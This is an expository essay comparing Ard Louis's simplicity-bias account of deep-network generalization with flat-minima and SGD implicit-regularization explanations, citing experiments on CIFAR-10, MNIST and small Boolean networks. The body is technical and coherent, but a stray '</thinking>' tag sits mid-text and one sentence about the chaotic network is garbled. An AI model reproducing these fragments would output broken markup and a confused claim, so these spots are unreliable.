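# Ard Louis's account of why deep networks generalize, compared with its rivals

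## The memorization puzzle and Louis's answer

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets the parameters using labelled examples, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts them to lower the error on a small random batch of data. A network generalizes if it also labels new inputs correctly. Its generalization error is the share of new inputs it gets wrong, which researchers estimate on a separate test set. Modern networks are overparameterized, meaning they have many more parameters than training examples. Classical statistics suggests that such models will overfit, fitting the accidents of the training sample and then predicting badly. Deep networks mostly don't, and researchers don't agree on why.

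Ard Louis, a theoretical physicist at Oxford, has argued with his co-authors since 2018 that deep networks generalize mostly because of how their parameters map to functions, which is set before any training happens. Rival explanations are based on the flatness of the solutions that training reaches, SGD itself, the size of the weights and the confidence of the outputs, or the mathematics of infinitely wide networks.

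### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave the puzzle its present form. They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. Then they replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same networks again, with the same settings. Random labels have no connection to the pictures, so there is nothing to learn, and one might expect training to stall. It took only slightly longer. These are the accuracies, in percent, without any added regularization:

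| Network | Parameters | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. Networks also fitted images of pure Gaussian noise. An Inception network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories on the much larger ImageNet collection.

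Regularizers limit how freely a model can fit its training data. Two examples are a penalty on large weights and training on randomly cropped images. Adding both raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05% and AlexNet's from 76.07% to 81.22%, so they help, but the networks generalize without them. They also don't reliably prevent memorization. With the weight penalty on, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted the random labels, though AlexNet did not.

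This is a problem for classical theory, which bounds the gap between training and test error by the capacity of the whole class of functions a model can express. One measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Another, Rademacher complexity, is the average, over random ±1 labels, of the best agreement that any function in the class can reach, where 1 is a perfect fit. A network that fits random labels scores about 1, so the resulting bound allows any test error. A better capacity measure wouldn't help, because the network and its class of functions are the same in both runs. Any number that depends only on the class is therefore the same for the Inception network with 14% error and the one with 90%.

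None of this contradicts the theory. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that a guarantee for every possible data distribution requires low capacity. A network without that guarantee may still do well on data that suit it. The question is then which data suit a neural network, and why.

### The parameter-function map

A network's parameters affect its predictions only through the function they produce. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, therefore study the parameter-function map, which takes each parameter setting θ to the function f_θ that the network computes. In their experiments, a function is the full list of labels that the network assigns to a fixed set of inputs, so two parameter settings that give the same list produce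 the same function. Some functions are produced by vastly more settings than others.

To measure this, one can draw the parameters at random, typically from a Gaussian distribution, and note which function results. The probability of getting a function f is its prior, P(f), which can also be thought of as the volume of f, meaning the share of parameter space it occupies.

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. Louis claims that P(f) supplies most of the inductive bias of deep networks. This claim depends on three premises.

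1. The map has a simplicity bias: P(f) tends to fall exponentially as the descriptive complexity of f, roughly the length of its shortest description, rises.
2. Among the functions that fit the training data, SGD finds each one roughly in proportion to its P(f).
3. The functions that people want networks to learn are themselves simple.

If all three premises hold, training usually ends at a simple function that fits the data, and such a function is likely to be close to the target. Those who credit SGD itself for generalization mainly dispute the premise about SGD.

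The same network can memorize random labels because its bias toward simple functions only matters among functions that fit the data. Under Bayes' rule, a function f that fits the training set S has probability P(f)/P(S), where P(f) is its prior probability and P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit S. A function that doesn't fit has probability zero. Random labels rule out practically every simple function. There are fewer than 2^k descriptions shorter than k bits, but 2^m ways to put two labels on m examples, so the chance that a random labelling has a description more than 20 bits shorter than the labelling itself is below one in a million. The remaining functions are complex, and each has a tiny P(f). Random sampling would almost never find one, but gradient descent can, because it follows the slope of the error until it reaches a solution.

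### Why simple functions should take up more room

The theoretical case for simplicity bias comes from work on maps in general. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, start from Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest computer program that prints x. Suppose a map from inputs to outputs is easy to describe. Anyone who has the map can run through all its inputs and calculate P(x), the fraction that produce each output x. A standard code then gives x a codeword of about −log₂ P(x) bits, so frequent outputs get short codewords and rare ones get long codewords. An output with probability 1/1,000 gets about 10 bits. The codeword, together with the fixed instructions for listing the outputs, is a description of x. The shortest description of x therefore can't be much longer than the codeword, so a frequent output must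 be simple.

No algorithm computes K exactly. Dingle and colleagues substitute an estimate based on how well a compression program shrinks x, and absorb the slack into two constants that depend on the map but not on the output. For a network, where the inputs are parameter settings and the outputs are functions, the bound reads

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b).

The map must be nonlinear and simple compared with its outputs. It must have many outputs and many more inputs than outputs, and it must not produce pseudorandom strings such as the digits of π, which have short programs that a compressor can't find. The bound did well on RNA folding, a model of the body's daily clock, and a financial trading model.

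This is only an upper bound, however. A map that gave every output the same small probability would satisfy it, and Valle Pérez and colleagues concede that their argument limits how a map can be biased but does not prove that any map is. The bound also allows simple outputs to be rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2020) shows that outputs far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs, and since few inputs are simple, these outputs can't add up to much probability. Still, in 2024 *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* listed which systems show simplicity bias as an open question, so researchers have to measure whether neural networks do.

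### Counting functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues did so on a network small enough to count. It takes 7 binary inputs, has two hidden layers of 40 units, and gives one binary output. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so a function is a string of 128 bits, and there are 2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38 of them. The team drew random parameters up to 10^10 times, tallied the functions and ranked them by frequency. The tallies closely followed a curve with no adjustable constants:

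P(rank) = 1/(ln(2^128) × rank).

Since ln(2^128) is about 88.7, the most common function on the curve has a probability of 1/88.7, or 1.1%. Without bias, every function would have a probability of about 3 × 10^−39, so the bias makes the top function about 10^36 times more common. Changing the distribution of the random parameters barely changed the curve, and the frequent functions all had low complexity.

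The curve fits the measured probabilities very well, and Valle Pérez and colleagues extrapolate it to a range of 39 orders of magnitude in P(f), most of which the experiment can't measure. Ten billion draws can only pick out functions with probabilities above roughly 10^−10. On the fitted curve, these are roughly the hundred million most probable functions, which together have about a fifth of the total probability.

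Counting how often each function appears is impractical for image data, because a thousand images with two possible labels allow 2^1000 functions, and most would never turn up twice. Louis's group instead uses a neural network Gaussian process (NNGP). If a network has infinitely wide layers and random parameters, its raw outputs on any fixed set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, whose correlations can be calculated from the architecture. P(f) is then the probability that the outputs have the pattern of positive and negative signs that matches f. That probability has no simple formula, so the group approximates it numerically.

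The check against real networks was encouraging but small: on ten handwritten digits, 10^7 draws from a network with layers of 784 units gave nearly the same frequencies as the Gaussian process. For 1,000 inputs, they could only compare two approximations, whose log-probabilities differed by less than about 10%. That is looser than it sounds. If the natural logarithm of a probability is −500, a 10% difference is a factor of e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. The method can tell apart labellings whose probabilities differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude, which is often enough, but nobody should read its values as precise. With it the group found the same pattern in a four-layer convolutional network labelling 1,000 CIFAR-10 images: more probable labellings were simpler. (The same tool estimates P(S), which the group's error bounds require.)

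### Turning the bias down

This evidence was only correlational, since typical networks have the bias and generalize, but some other property might make them generalize. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, a 2025 *Nature Communications* paper with Louis as senior author, Mingard, Rees and colleagues found a way to vary the bias. They replaced the usual ReLU activation, which passes positive values and blocks negative ones, with tanh, which has an S-shaped response. Raising σ_w, the spread of the random weights, moves a deep tanh network from an ordered regime into a chaotic one, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. The bias towards simple functions weakens in the chaotic regime.

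They trained networks with ten layers of 40 units on 64 of the 128 inputs in the same 7-input problem until the training error was zero, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one uniformly at random does no better than chance. The σ_w = 1 network generalized much better than the σ_w = 8 network on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones. Over 1,000 training runs per target, the σ_w = 1 network mostly learned functions simpler than the target, and the σ_w = 8 network mostly learned functions more complex than it.

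What surprised me least about the chaotic network's failure, one might think, is that it has no bias left.

In fact it has plenty, since its simplest functions are still about 10^25 times more probable than the average function. The difference comes from the number of functions with complexity K, which grows as 2^K. If P(f) shrinks as 2^−K, the two cancel, and a random draw is about equally likely to land at any level of complexity. The σ_w = 1 network nearly does this. If the prior shrinks only as 2^(−0.9K), the total probability at each level grows as 2^(0.1K), and over a range of 128 bits the most complex level is some 7,000 times more likely than the simplest. In a commentary for Oxford's physics department, Louis notes that there are many versions of Occam's razor and that the one networks use had been elusive. The paper identifies it as this exponential version, with very little room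 for a weaker one.

σ_w also sets the weights from which SGD starts, so a large value might spoil the training as well as the prior. But Mingard and colleagues also predicted, without any training, where trained networks would end up, by multiplying the prior by a term that depends only on the data. The prediction showed the same shift and agreed well with the trained networks across three targets and several training-set sizes. On 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, error again rose with σ_w and with depth. Those systems are too large for the full calculation, so the evidence there is only that the results resemble those from the smaller systems.

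The journal released the referees' reports and the replies in a *Peer Review File*. One referee called the 7-input setting "extremely unrealistic" and never came round. The authors compared it to the Ising model, a drastically simplified magnet from which physicists learned a great deal about real ones, and added a test with 128 inputs. There an ordinary network generalized on simple functions and not on complex ones, while networks with slightly larger σ_w didn't generalize at all. Another referee thought that the theory of infinitely wide networks had largely settled the matter. The authors replied that this theory can calculate the error once one knows how well network and task match, but does not explain why they match; for that one has to look at the functions the network could have chosen and didn't. This referee then recommended publication. I find the second exchange the more important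 one, since a bigger toy is still a toy.</thinking>### Which networks, and which tasks

The best independent test of random networks is *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024). They gave networks random weights, evaluated them on a grid of points and measured the resulting functions' frequency content, the order of the polynomials needed to describe them, and their compressibility. Virtually all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which let a signal skip a layer, and layer normalization, which rescales the signal, reduced it. An untrained GPT-2, an early language model, also produced fairly compressible text, and swapping its activation functions changed the complexity much as it did in the small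 networks.

The simplicity bias is therefore real, but only some network designs have it. This is only a minor problem for Louis's account, because P(f) depends on the architecture anyway, but it does rule out appealing to the bound for neural networks in general. The theory of how depth affects the bias is still incomplete. The London Institute's *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (2026), the abstract of a talk by the physicist Thomas Fink, reports a proof that depth drives an exactly solvable layered machine towards exponential simplicity bias, whereas depth weakens this bias in tanh networks with large weights.

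The results don't seem to depend much on the choice of complexity measure. The three scores in *Neural Redshift* agree closely, and Valle Pérez and colleagues got similar results with the length of the shortest Boolean formula and with sensitivity to changes in the input. But the measures don't agree perfectly, and Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the length of a description always depends on the language it's written in. Switching languages changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, which is negligible for very long strings but may not be for a string of 128 bits.

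They mainly object to the premise that real-world targets are simple. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of a single function to generalization, as classical theorems do for the capacity of a class of functions. Preferring simple functions works if the targets are simple, but their simplicity is a substantive assumption about the world, or about how people assemble datasets. One can't establish it by pointing to the success of neural networks, because the assumption is meant to explain that success.

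The assumption also fails for some tasks. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to design new activation functions for more than 20 datasets. For image classification, it found functions similar to ReLU that performed almost no better. For tables of mixed data, regression (predicting a number) and some arithmetic tasks, it found activations that favour more complex functions and generalize better. In one comparison, ReLU became a poor choice when the network had to output the digit in the same images as a number instead of choosing among ten classes. Whether a target is simple therefore depends on the task as well as the data, and most of the evidence for Louis's account comes from classification, where the assumption is most likely to hold.

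### Two questions about generalization

Mingard and colleagues separate two questions that people often confuse. The first is why models with so much capacity generalize at all, which the statistician Leo Breiman was already asking in 1995. The second is how to improve a network that already generalizes reasonably well, by changing its architecture, tuning its settings or augmenting its data. Valle Pérez and colleagues put the gains from most practical tricks at a few percent of accuracy. Louis's account addresses the first question.

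That is about right for regularizers, which added 3 points to Inception's test accuracy and 5 to AlexNet's in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. Architecture made a larger difference. Without regularizers, Inception beat the three-layer fully connected network by 33 points, although both memorized random labels perfectly. Louis set out to explain the fully connected network's improvement from guessing to 52%, but Inception's further improvement to 86% is nearly as large. His account might cover some of that too, because a different architecture has a different P(f). Mingard and colleagues don't claim that it covers everything. They expect feature learning, the way training reshapes a network's internal representations, to be important in explaining why deep networks beat other methods on large datasets, and they attribute much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 to biases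 that the optimizer adds.

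## Flat minima

A minimum is a point in parameter space where no small step lowers the loss, the measure of training error that SGD is used to reduce. The minimum is flat if the loss barely changes when the parameters move a little, and sharp if the loss rises steeply. Many researchers think that flat minima generalize better than sharp ones, and that SGD tends to find the flat ones. This is close to Louis's account, because a function that takes up a lot of parameter space usually corresponds to flat minima. They disagree over whether generalization is explained by flatness or by how much parameter space the function takes up.

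### Fewer bits

The argument for flatness dates from the 1990s, when Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* considered how precisely a network's weights must be specified. At a sharp minimum, a small rounding error spoils the fit, so every weight needs many digits, whereas rough values are enough at a flat one. A weight that can be off by 0.1 needs about 6.6 (log₂ 100) fewer bits than one that can be off by only 0.001. The minimum description length principle favours models that take few bits to describe, so flat minima should generalize better.

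Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built a training algorithm on this idea. They defined a box around each acceptable set of weights, within which the error stays tolerable. If Δw_i is half the box's width along weight i, describing the weights takes about Σ −log Δw_i bits, and the algorithm minimizes this number together with the training error. They tried it on 200 noisy data points, in a task where no method could get below 9.27% error. Ten conventionally trained networks had error rates 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit, and ten networks trained with the new algorithm were at most 0.25 points above it.

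That algorithm is designed to find flat minima. Ordinary training isn't, so if flatness explains why ordinary networks generalize, something else must lead them to flat minima.

### Batch size

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, proposed that the noise in small batches does this. They trained six networks, either on batches of 256 examples or on batches containing 10% of the training data, until the loss stopped improving. They used Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each parameter, and repeated each experiment from five random starting points. To measure sharpness, they searched a small box C around the solution w for the point with the highest loss L:

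sharpness = 100 × (max over w′ in C of L(w′) − L(w)) / (1 + L(w)).

Each weight could move by at most ε(|w_i| + 1). These are the results for ε = 0.001, with test accuracy in percent:

| Network and data | Test, small batch | Test, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03 | 97.81 | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02 | 59.45 | 1.39 | 310.64 |
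| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04 | 77.26 | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24 | 87.26 | 8.68 | 925.32 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58 | 46.45 | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08 | 57.81 | 12.83 | 421.84 |

If the loss starts near zero, a sharpness of 925 means that it can rise to about 9 inside the box, compared with 2.3 for guessing evenly among ten classes. Large batches led to sharper minima and worse test accuracy in all six cases. Keskar and colleagues argue that this happens because the gradient from a small batch is noisy enough to push the network out of a sharp minimum, while the more accurate gradient from a large batch lets the network settle there.

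However, the increases in sharpness don't closely match the drops in accuracy. On MNIST, sharpness rose more than 160-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 points, while on CIFAR-100 the shallow network's sharpness rose ninefold and its accuracy fell by 3 points. When Keskar and colleagues added shifted, rotated and mirrored training images, the deep CIFAR-10 network did as well with large batches as with small ones (90.26% against 89.82%), but its large-batch sharpness was still 469.

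Batch size also turned out not to be the real cause. With a fixed number of passes through the data, larger batches mean fewer updates. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, found that the weights' distance from their starting point grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates, so large-batch networks stay closer to where they started. They raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, by the square root of the increase in batch size, and trained longer to keep the number of updates the same. A batch 16 times larger gets a learning rate 4 times higher and 16 times as many passes. Together with a change to how the network normalizes its internal signals, this eliminated the gap. Keskar and colleagues had missed this because they stopped training when the loss stopped improving. Hoffer and colleagues found that training at a high learning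 rate keeps helping long after the error curves look level. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, similarly reports no loss of accuracy on ImageNet for batches of up to 8,192 images.

This does not rule out that flatness itself matters. Hoffer and colleagues assume it does. In their model, reaching a minimum of width d takes roughly exp(d) updates, so wide minima need long training.

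### One function, many curvatures

A more basic problem is that the same function can correspond to a flat minimum or a sharp one. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, pointed out that if you multiply the weights going into a ReLU unit by 10 and divide the weights coming out by 10, the network still computes the same function. This rescaling can change the sharpness of the minimum without changing the test error.

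Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and is trained to output 1 when the input is 1. The loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero both at w₁ = w₂ = 1 and at w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1. The network computes the same function at both points. The curvature along w₂, meaning the second derivative of the loss, is w₁², which is 1 at the first point and 100 at the second. Adding 0.1 to w₂ raises the loss to 0.005 at the first point and to 0.5 at the second.

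Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum with some curvature has an equivalent with arbitrarily high curvature. Measuring the size of the whole connected low-loss region, as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition suggests, doesn't distinguish between minima either. In the example, that region is a band around the curve w₁w₂ = 1 and has infinite area. The same holds for ReLU networks generally, so all minima are equally flat by this measure. One version of Keskar's sharpness, which searches only 100 random directions, was robust to the rescaling, and large-batch minima were sharper by that measure too. But Dinh and colleagues could make this sharpness arbitrarily low by writing each weight vector as a length and a direction, as some practitioners do.

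Nobody disputes the mathematics, but it doesn't show whether training ever ends at such lopsided points. In *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, Wu, Zhu and E (2017) replied that a network's weights start near zero and mostly stay there, so curvature remains informative about the solutions that training finds.

### From flatness to volume

Earlier work had compared good solutions with slightly better ones. Wu and colleagues instead asked why training almost never finds the solutions that fit the training data perfectly but do no better than chance on new data.

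They produced such solutions by training the network on the correct training set together with an attack set, which consists of extra examples with deliberately wrong labels. The network still fits the training set, but its test accuracy collapses, and a larger attack set lowers it further. On MNIST, the bad solutions had much higher curvature than the good ones. The same was true of a 32-layer network trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

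A solution's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training reaches it. Wu and colleagues concluded that good solutions have far larger basins than bad ones, so a random starting point almost certainly lies in a good basin. They thought SGD contributed little, since training on the full data set at every step lowered accuracy on MNIST by at most 1.5 points. But they estimated basin size from curvature, which couldn't distinguish between solutions of similar quality, and they wrote that "a better non-local quantity is necessary."

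Louis's group thinks that P(f) is that quantity. In their 2018 paper, Valle Pérez and colleagues called Wu and colleagues' argument a tantalizing suggestion that still doesn't explain why solutions differ so much in flatness or basin volume. They attribute the differences to the simplicity bias, which should give simple functions vastly larger basins. Their criticism is a little harsh, because Wu and colleagues had part of an answer. They proved for two-layer networks that a function whose output changes steeply with its input must have large weights or high curvature, so complex functions with small weights have to be sharp. But the theorem doesn't give the volume of each function, which Louis's group had measured.

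### Flatness against P(f)

The group's second argument is that flatness is an imperfect local measure of P(f). The region of parameter space that produces a given function can have both flat and steep parts, and curvature describes only the point where training stopped. P(f) is the total probability of the region under a fixed distribution of parameters, so it is always finite. Rescaling does not change P(f), because it only moves the network within the region.

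Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) compared flatness with P(f) in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, with Louis as senior author. They first looked at the 1,000 functions that SGD found most often with the 7-input network from the group's earlier work. Flatness and P(f) agreed well for these functions, and the flattest and most probable function was the trivial one that gives every input the same label.

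They then trained networks to sort images into two classes. The MNIST task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with 500 training and 1,000 test images. The CIFAR-10 task was to tell cars from cats, with 5,000 training and 2,000 test images. One network was small, with two hidden layers of 40 units, and the other was ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. The group varied the size of the attack set, up to the size of the training set, to get functions that all fitted the training data but had very different test errors. For each function they measured Keskar's sharpness as soon as the training error reached zero, and estimated P(f) with the Gaussian process method.

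With plain SGD, test error followed log P(f) closely for both networks on both data sets. It also followed flatness, but with much more scatter. When the group trained the small network with Adam instead, flatness stopped tracking test error, while the link between log P(f) and test error barely changed. On MNIST, the same happened with three other variants of SGD and with Entropy-SGD, which is designed to find flat minima. Two measures based directly on curvature also stopped tracking test error under Adam.

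Flatness still tracked error when the small network learned MNIST by full-batch gradient descent, which has no batch noise. The correlation also held when plain SGD continued well beyond zero training error, and when the training set had 10,000 MNIST images instead of 500. For ResNet-50, switching from SGD to Adam made less difference, but Adam struggled to fit the larger attack sets, so that comparison covers a narrower range of errors. Zhang, Reid and colleagues had not expected the optimizer to matter so much, and they don't know why it does.

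They also applied Dinh's rescaling partway through training. The small network reached zero training error on MNIST after 140 passes through the data. Over the next 500, its sharpness kept falling although the function stayed the same, which is already a problem for flatness as an explanation. At pass 639 they multiplied one layer's weights by 5.9 and divided the next layer's by the same number. Sharpness rose sharply, but P(f) did not change. The gradients were now so steep that the next steps of SGD moved the network away from its solution. It soon returned to nearly the same function, and the sharpness fell again. With a factor of 5.0, the sharpness still spiked, but the network stayed at its solution throughout.

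The group takes this as evidence against flatness, and it does count against sharpness as a numerical measure. But the quick recovery also supports Wu and colleagues' reply to Dinh, because SGD doesn't stay long at an artificially sharpened point. Zhang, Reid and colleagues themselves call such regions "unnatural".

We should expect a close link between log P(f) and error if the prior favours simple functions and the true labels are simple. Suppose a network gets 100 of 1,000 test images wrong in no particular pattern. Describing its function means specifying which 100, which takes about 464 bits, so the prior should make this function enormously less probable than the correct one. More errors mean a longer description and so a lower probability. The experiment therefore tests two of Louis's premises at once, the simplicity bias and the simplicity of the task, and it would be good to repeat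 it on a task with complex labels.

### A bound for a single function

There is some theory behind the link. The 2021 paper uses a bound that David McAllester published in 1998. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples, every function f that fits them all satisfies

error(f) ≤ (ln 1/P(f) + ln 1/δ) / m.

A function with true error e fits m random examples with probability (1 − e)^m, which is at most exp(−em). The proof allows each function a failure probability of δP(f). These probabilities add up to at most δ because the P(f) add up to at most 1. Setting exp(−em) equal to δP(f) and solving for e gives the bound, which holds for any P chosen before seeing the training data. If P(f) = exp(−1000), m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the error is about 10%.

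So the bound on the error grows in proportion to −log P(f), which fits the experiments. But it only limits how bad a probable function can be, and an improbable function may still generalize well. It can also be useless: with 500 training examples, any function less probable than e^−500 gets a bound above 100%. Zhang, Reid and colleagues say that they know of no tight bound for individual functions, and that their main result "still requires a proper theoretical underpinning". (The group's better-known bound uses the total probability of all functions that fit the data. It can't help here, because that total is the same for every function in an attack-set experiment.)

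### What flatness still has going for it

Defenders of flatness answer the rescaling problem by measuring curvature relative to the size of the weights. Several groups proposed versions of this in 2019, including Henning Petzka and colleagues, whose version is called relative flatness. The basic method is to multiply a layer's curvature by the square of its weights' norm. In the two-weight example, the curvature along w₂ times w₂² is 1 × 1 at the first point and 100 × 0.01 at the second, so both equal 1. Zhang, Reid and colleagues agree that these measures look promising, but object that they cancel only the rescaling of whole layers. Rescaling a single unit can still change them.

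The best evidence for flatness comes from a large comparison that Yiding Jiang and colleagues published in 2019. They varied seven kinds of training and architecture settings on two image data sets and tested 40 measures as predictors of generalization. Measures based on sharpness predicted it best, and much better than those based on the size of the weights. Louis's group replies that Jiang's team never used random labels, so they didn't vary the complexity of the data. Louis's group therefore sees the study as addressing how to improve a network that already generalizes, rather than why networks generalize at all.

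That reply is fair, but it limits what the 2021 experiments show. Jiang's sharpness measure is normalized by the weights, unlike the three measures that failed under Adam in those experiments. Louis's group has shown that the older measures are unreliable, but not that the better ones are.

Flatness is also useful in practice. Sharpness-aware minimization, introduced in 2020, trains a network to have a low loss throughout a small neighbourhood of its weights, not just at one point. Keskar and colleagues had considered the same goal in 2016 but found that the direct calculation took far too much computation. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) reports that such methods improve generalization on various tasks and reached the best results of the time on CIFAR. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the training produces a better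 network, though the change may affect more than flatness. Like Jiang's comparison, this evidence concerns networks that already generalize.

A practical drawback of P(f) is that the computation needed to estimate it grows quickly with the number of images. Zhang, Reid and colleagues suggest that a reliable local substitute related to flatness would still be worth finding. One candidate is the volume around a minimum, measured directly instead of inferred from curvature. The code released with *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) does this for networks trained on MNIST.

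## Implicit regularization by stochastic gradient descent

Flatness is only one property that SGD might favour. The broader theory of implicit regularization holds that, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, SGD tends to reach ones that generalize better than a random choice from the same set. If random settings that fit the data generalize just as well, the explanation lies in the network's design.

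Louis holds that two probabilities are nearly the same, a claim that can be tested. The first is the Bayesian posterior P_B(f|S), the probability of a function f when one draws parameters at random and keeps only the draws that fit the training set S. The second is P_SGD(f|S), the probability that SGD, started from random parameters and trained to zero error on S, ends at f.

### The widest margin

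The clearest proof of implicit regularization concerns linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line (or a flat surface, with more than two input variables). If one line separates the training examples perfectly, infinitely many others do too. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent converges towards the maximum-margin line, which runs down the middle of the widest empty strip between the classes, even though the loss contains no term that favors a wide strip.

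Let w be the classifier's weights, and let y = ±1 be the label of an example x. The logistic loss is ln(1 + exp(−y w·x)), which is close to exp(−y w·x) once the classifier gets the example right by a comfortable margin. Making w longer shrinks this loss but never brings it to zero, so gradient descent keeps lengthening w. Suppose two examples lie at distances 1 and 2 from the line. When w has length 1, their losses are roughly e^−1 and e^−2, a ratio of 2.7. When w has length 10, they are e^−10 and e^−20, a ratio of about 22,000. By then the updates depend almost entirely on the examples nearest the line, and they turn the line so that the strip widens.

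The starting point doesn't affect a linear classifier's final direction, because its loss has no separate valleys. A deep network's loss has many, and the one that training reaches depends on where it starts. Similar theorems exist for some networks, but according to *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020), most cover only one kind of network, and many assume that the loss converges to zero or that the weights settle into a direction. The weights also approach their final direction very slowly. The error in the direction shrinks like one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps.

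### Large basins

Louis's counter-argument draws on *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, in which Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compare the size of each function's basin of attraction with its volume. The two need not match, but if the volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, SGD would need an enormous bias of its own to reverse the ranking. For example, if f has 10^20 times the volume of g, and SGD reaches g a million times more often than its volume alone would predict, SGD is still 10^14 times more likely to reach f than g.

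Mingard and colleagues present this argument as a heuristic and don't expect it to hold for every kind of learner. It also has a gap, because it supports only the claim that SGD preserves the ranking of individual functions. Bad functions vastly outnumber good ones, so generalization depends on the total probability of each group. In the 7-input network, a slightly weaker simplicity bias let complex functions dominate. A mild preference in SGD that grew steadily with complexity could have the same effect.

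The idea comes from Louis's work on evolution. In 2014 Steffen Schaper and Louis described what they called the "arrival of the frequent". Many different RNA sequences fold into the same structure, and some structures have far more sequences than others. A population exploring sequences by mutation tends to find the common structures first. The chance of reaching a structure is roughly proportional to the chance that a random sequence folds into it, and RNA found in nature fits this pattern.

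The evolutionary analogy suits neural networks better than the more familiar one with statistical physics, in which gradient descent with simple random noise eventually samples from the Bayesian posterior. Reaching that point may take prohibitively long, and the noise in SGD is not of this simple kind. The evolutionary argument only concerns what the search reaches first, and Louis's group usually stops training as soon as the training error reaches zero. They still say the evolutionary analogy needs more work.

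### Counting where SGD ends up

In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 MNIST images for training and 100 for testing. Every network in the comparison fits the training images, so its labels on the 100 test images are enough to identify its function. This gives 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, possible functions.

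To estimate P_SGD, they drew random starting weights, trained until the network first labelled every training image correctly, and recorded the labels it gave the 100 test images. They repeated this a million times and counted how often each function appeared.

P_B is harder to estimate because random draws would almost never fit 10,000 images, so the group used the Gaussian process again. If the two classes have target values of −1 and +1, there is an exact formula for the distribution of test-image outputs given the training targets. The group drew a million sets of outputs from this distribution, converted each output to a label by its sign, and counted again.

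SGD did slightly worse than random sampling on this task, with an average error of 1.88% against the Gaussian process's 1.61%. Both methods found the same 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the Gaussian process's. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the total for each method. The two probabilities for these functions usually agreed within a factor of ten, while the average function has a probability of about 10^−30.

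Neither method produces functions with many errors, so the group constructed some by flipping test labels and estimated their P_B. P_B fell roughly exponentially as the errors increased. Only a steep fall can produce good generalization here, because more than half of all functions make between 47 and 53 errors, and only about one in 10^25 makes three or fewer. No such estimate exists for SGD, so the group can only conjecture that P_SGD falls in the same way.

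The close agreement is less surprising because, as they also found, errors on different test images were nearly independent, and some images were much more likely to cause errors than others. A function's probability is therefore roughly a product of 100 probabilities, one per image. Two methods will agree about the most common functions if they tend to misclassify the same few images, and any reasonable classifier may misread a 4 that looks like a 9. The agreement still shows that SGD adds little on this task, but it is weaker evidence that SGD samples functions in proportion to their volume.

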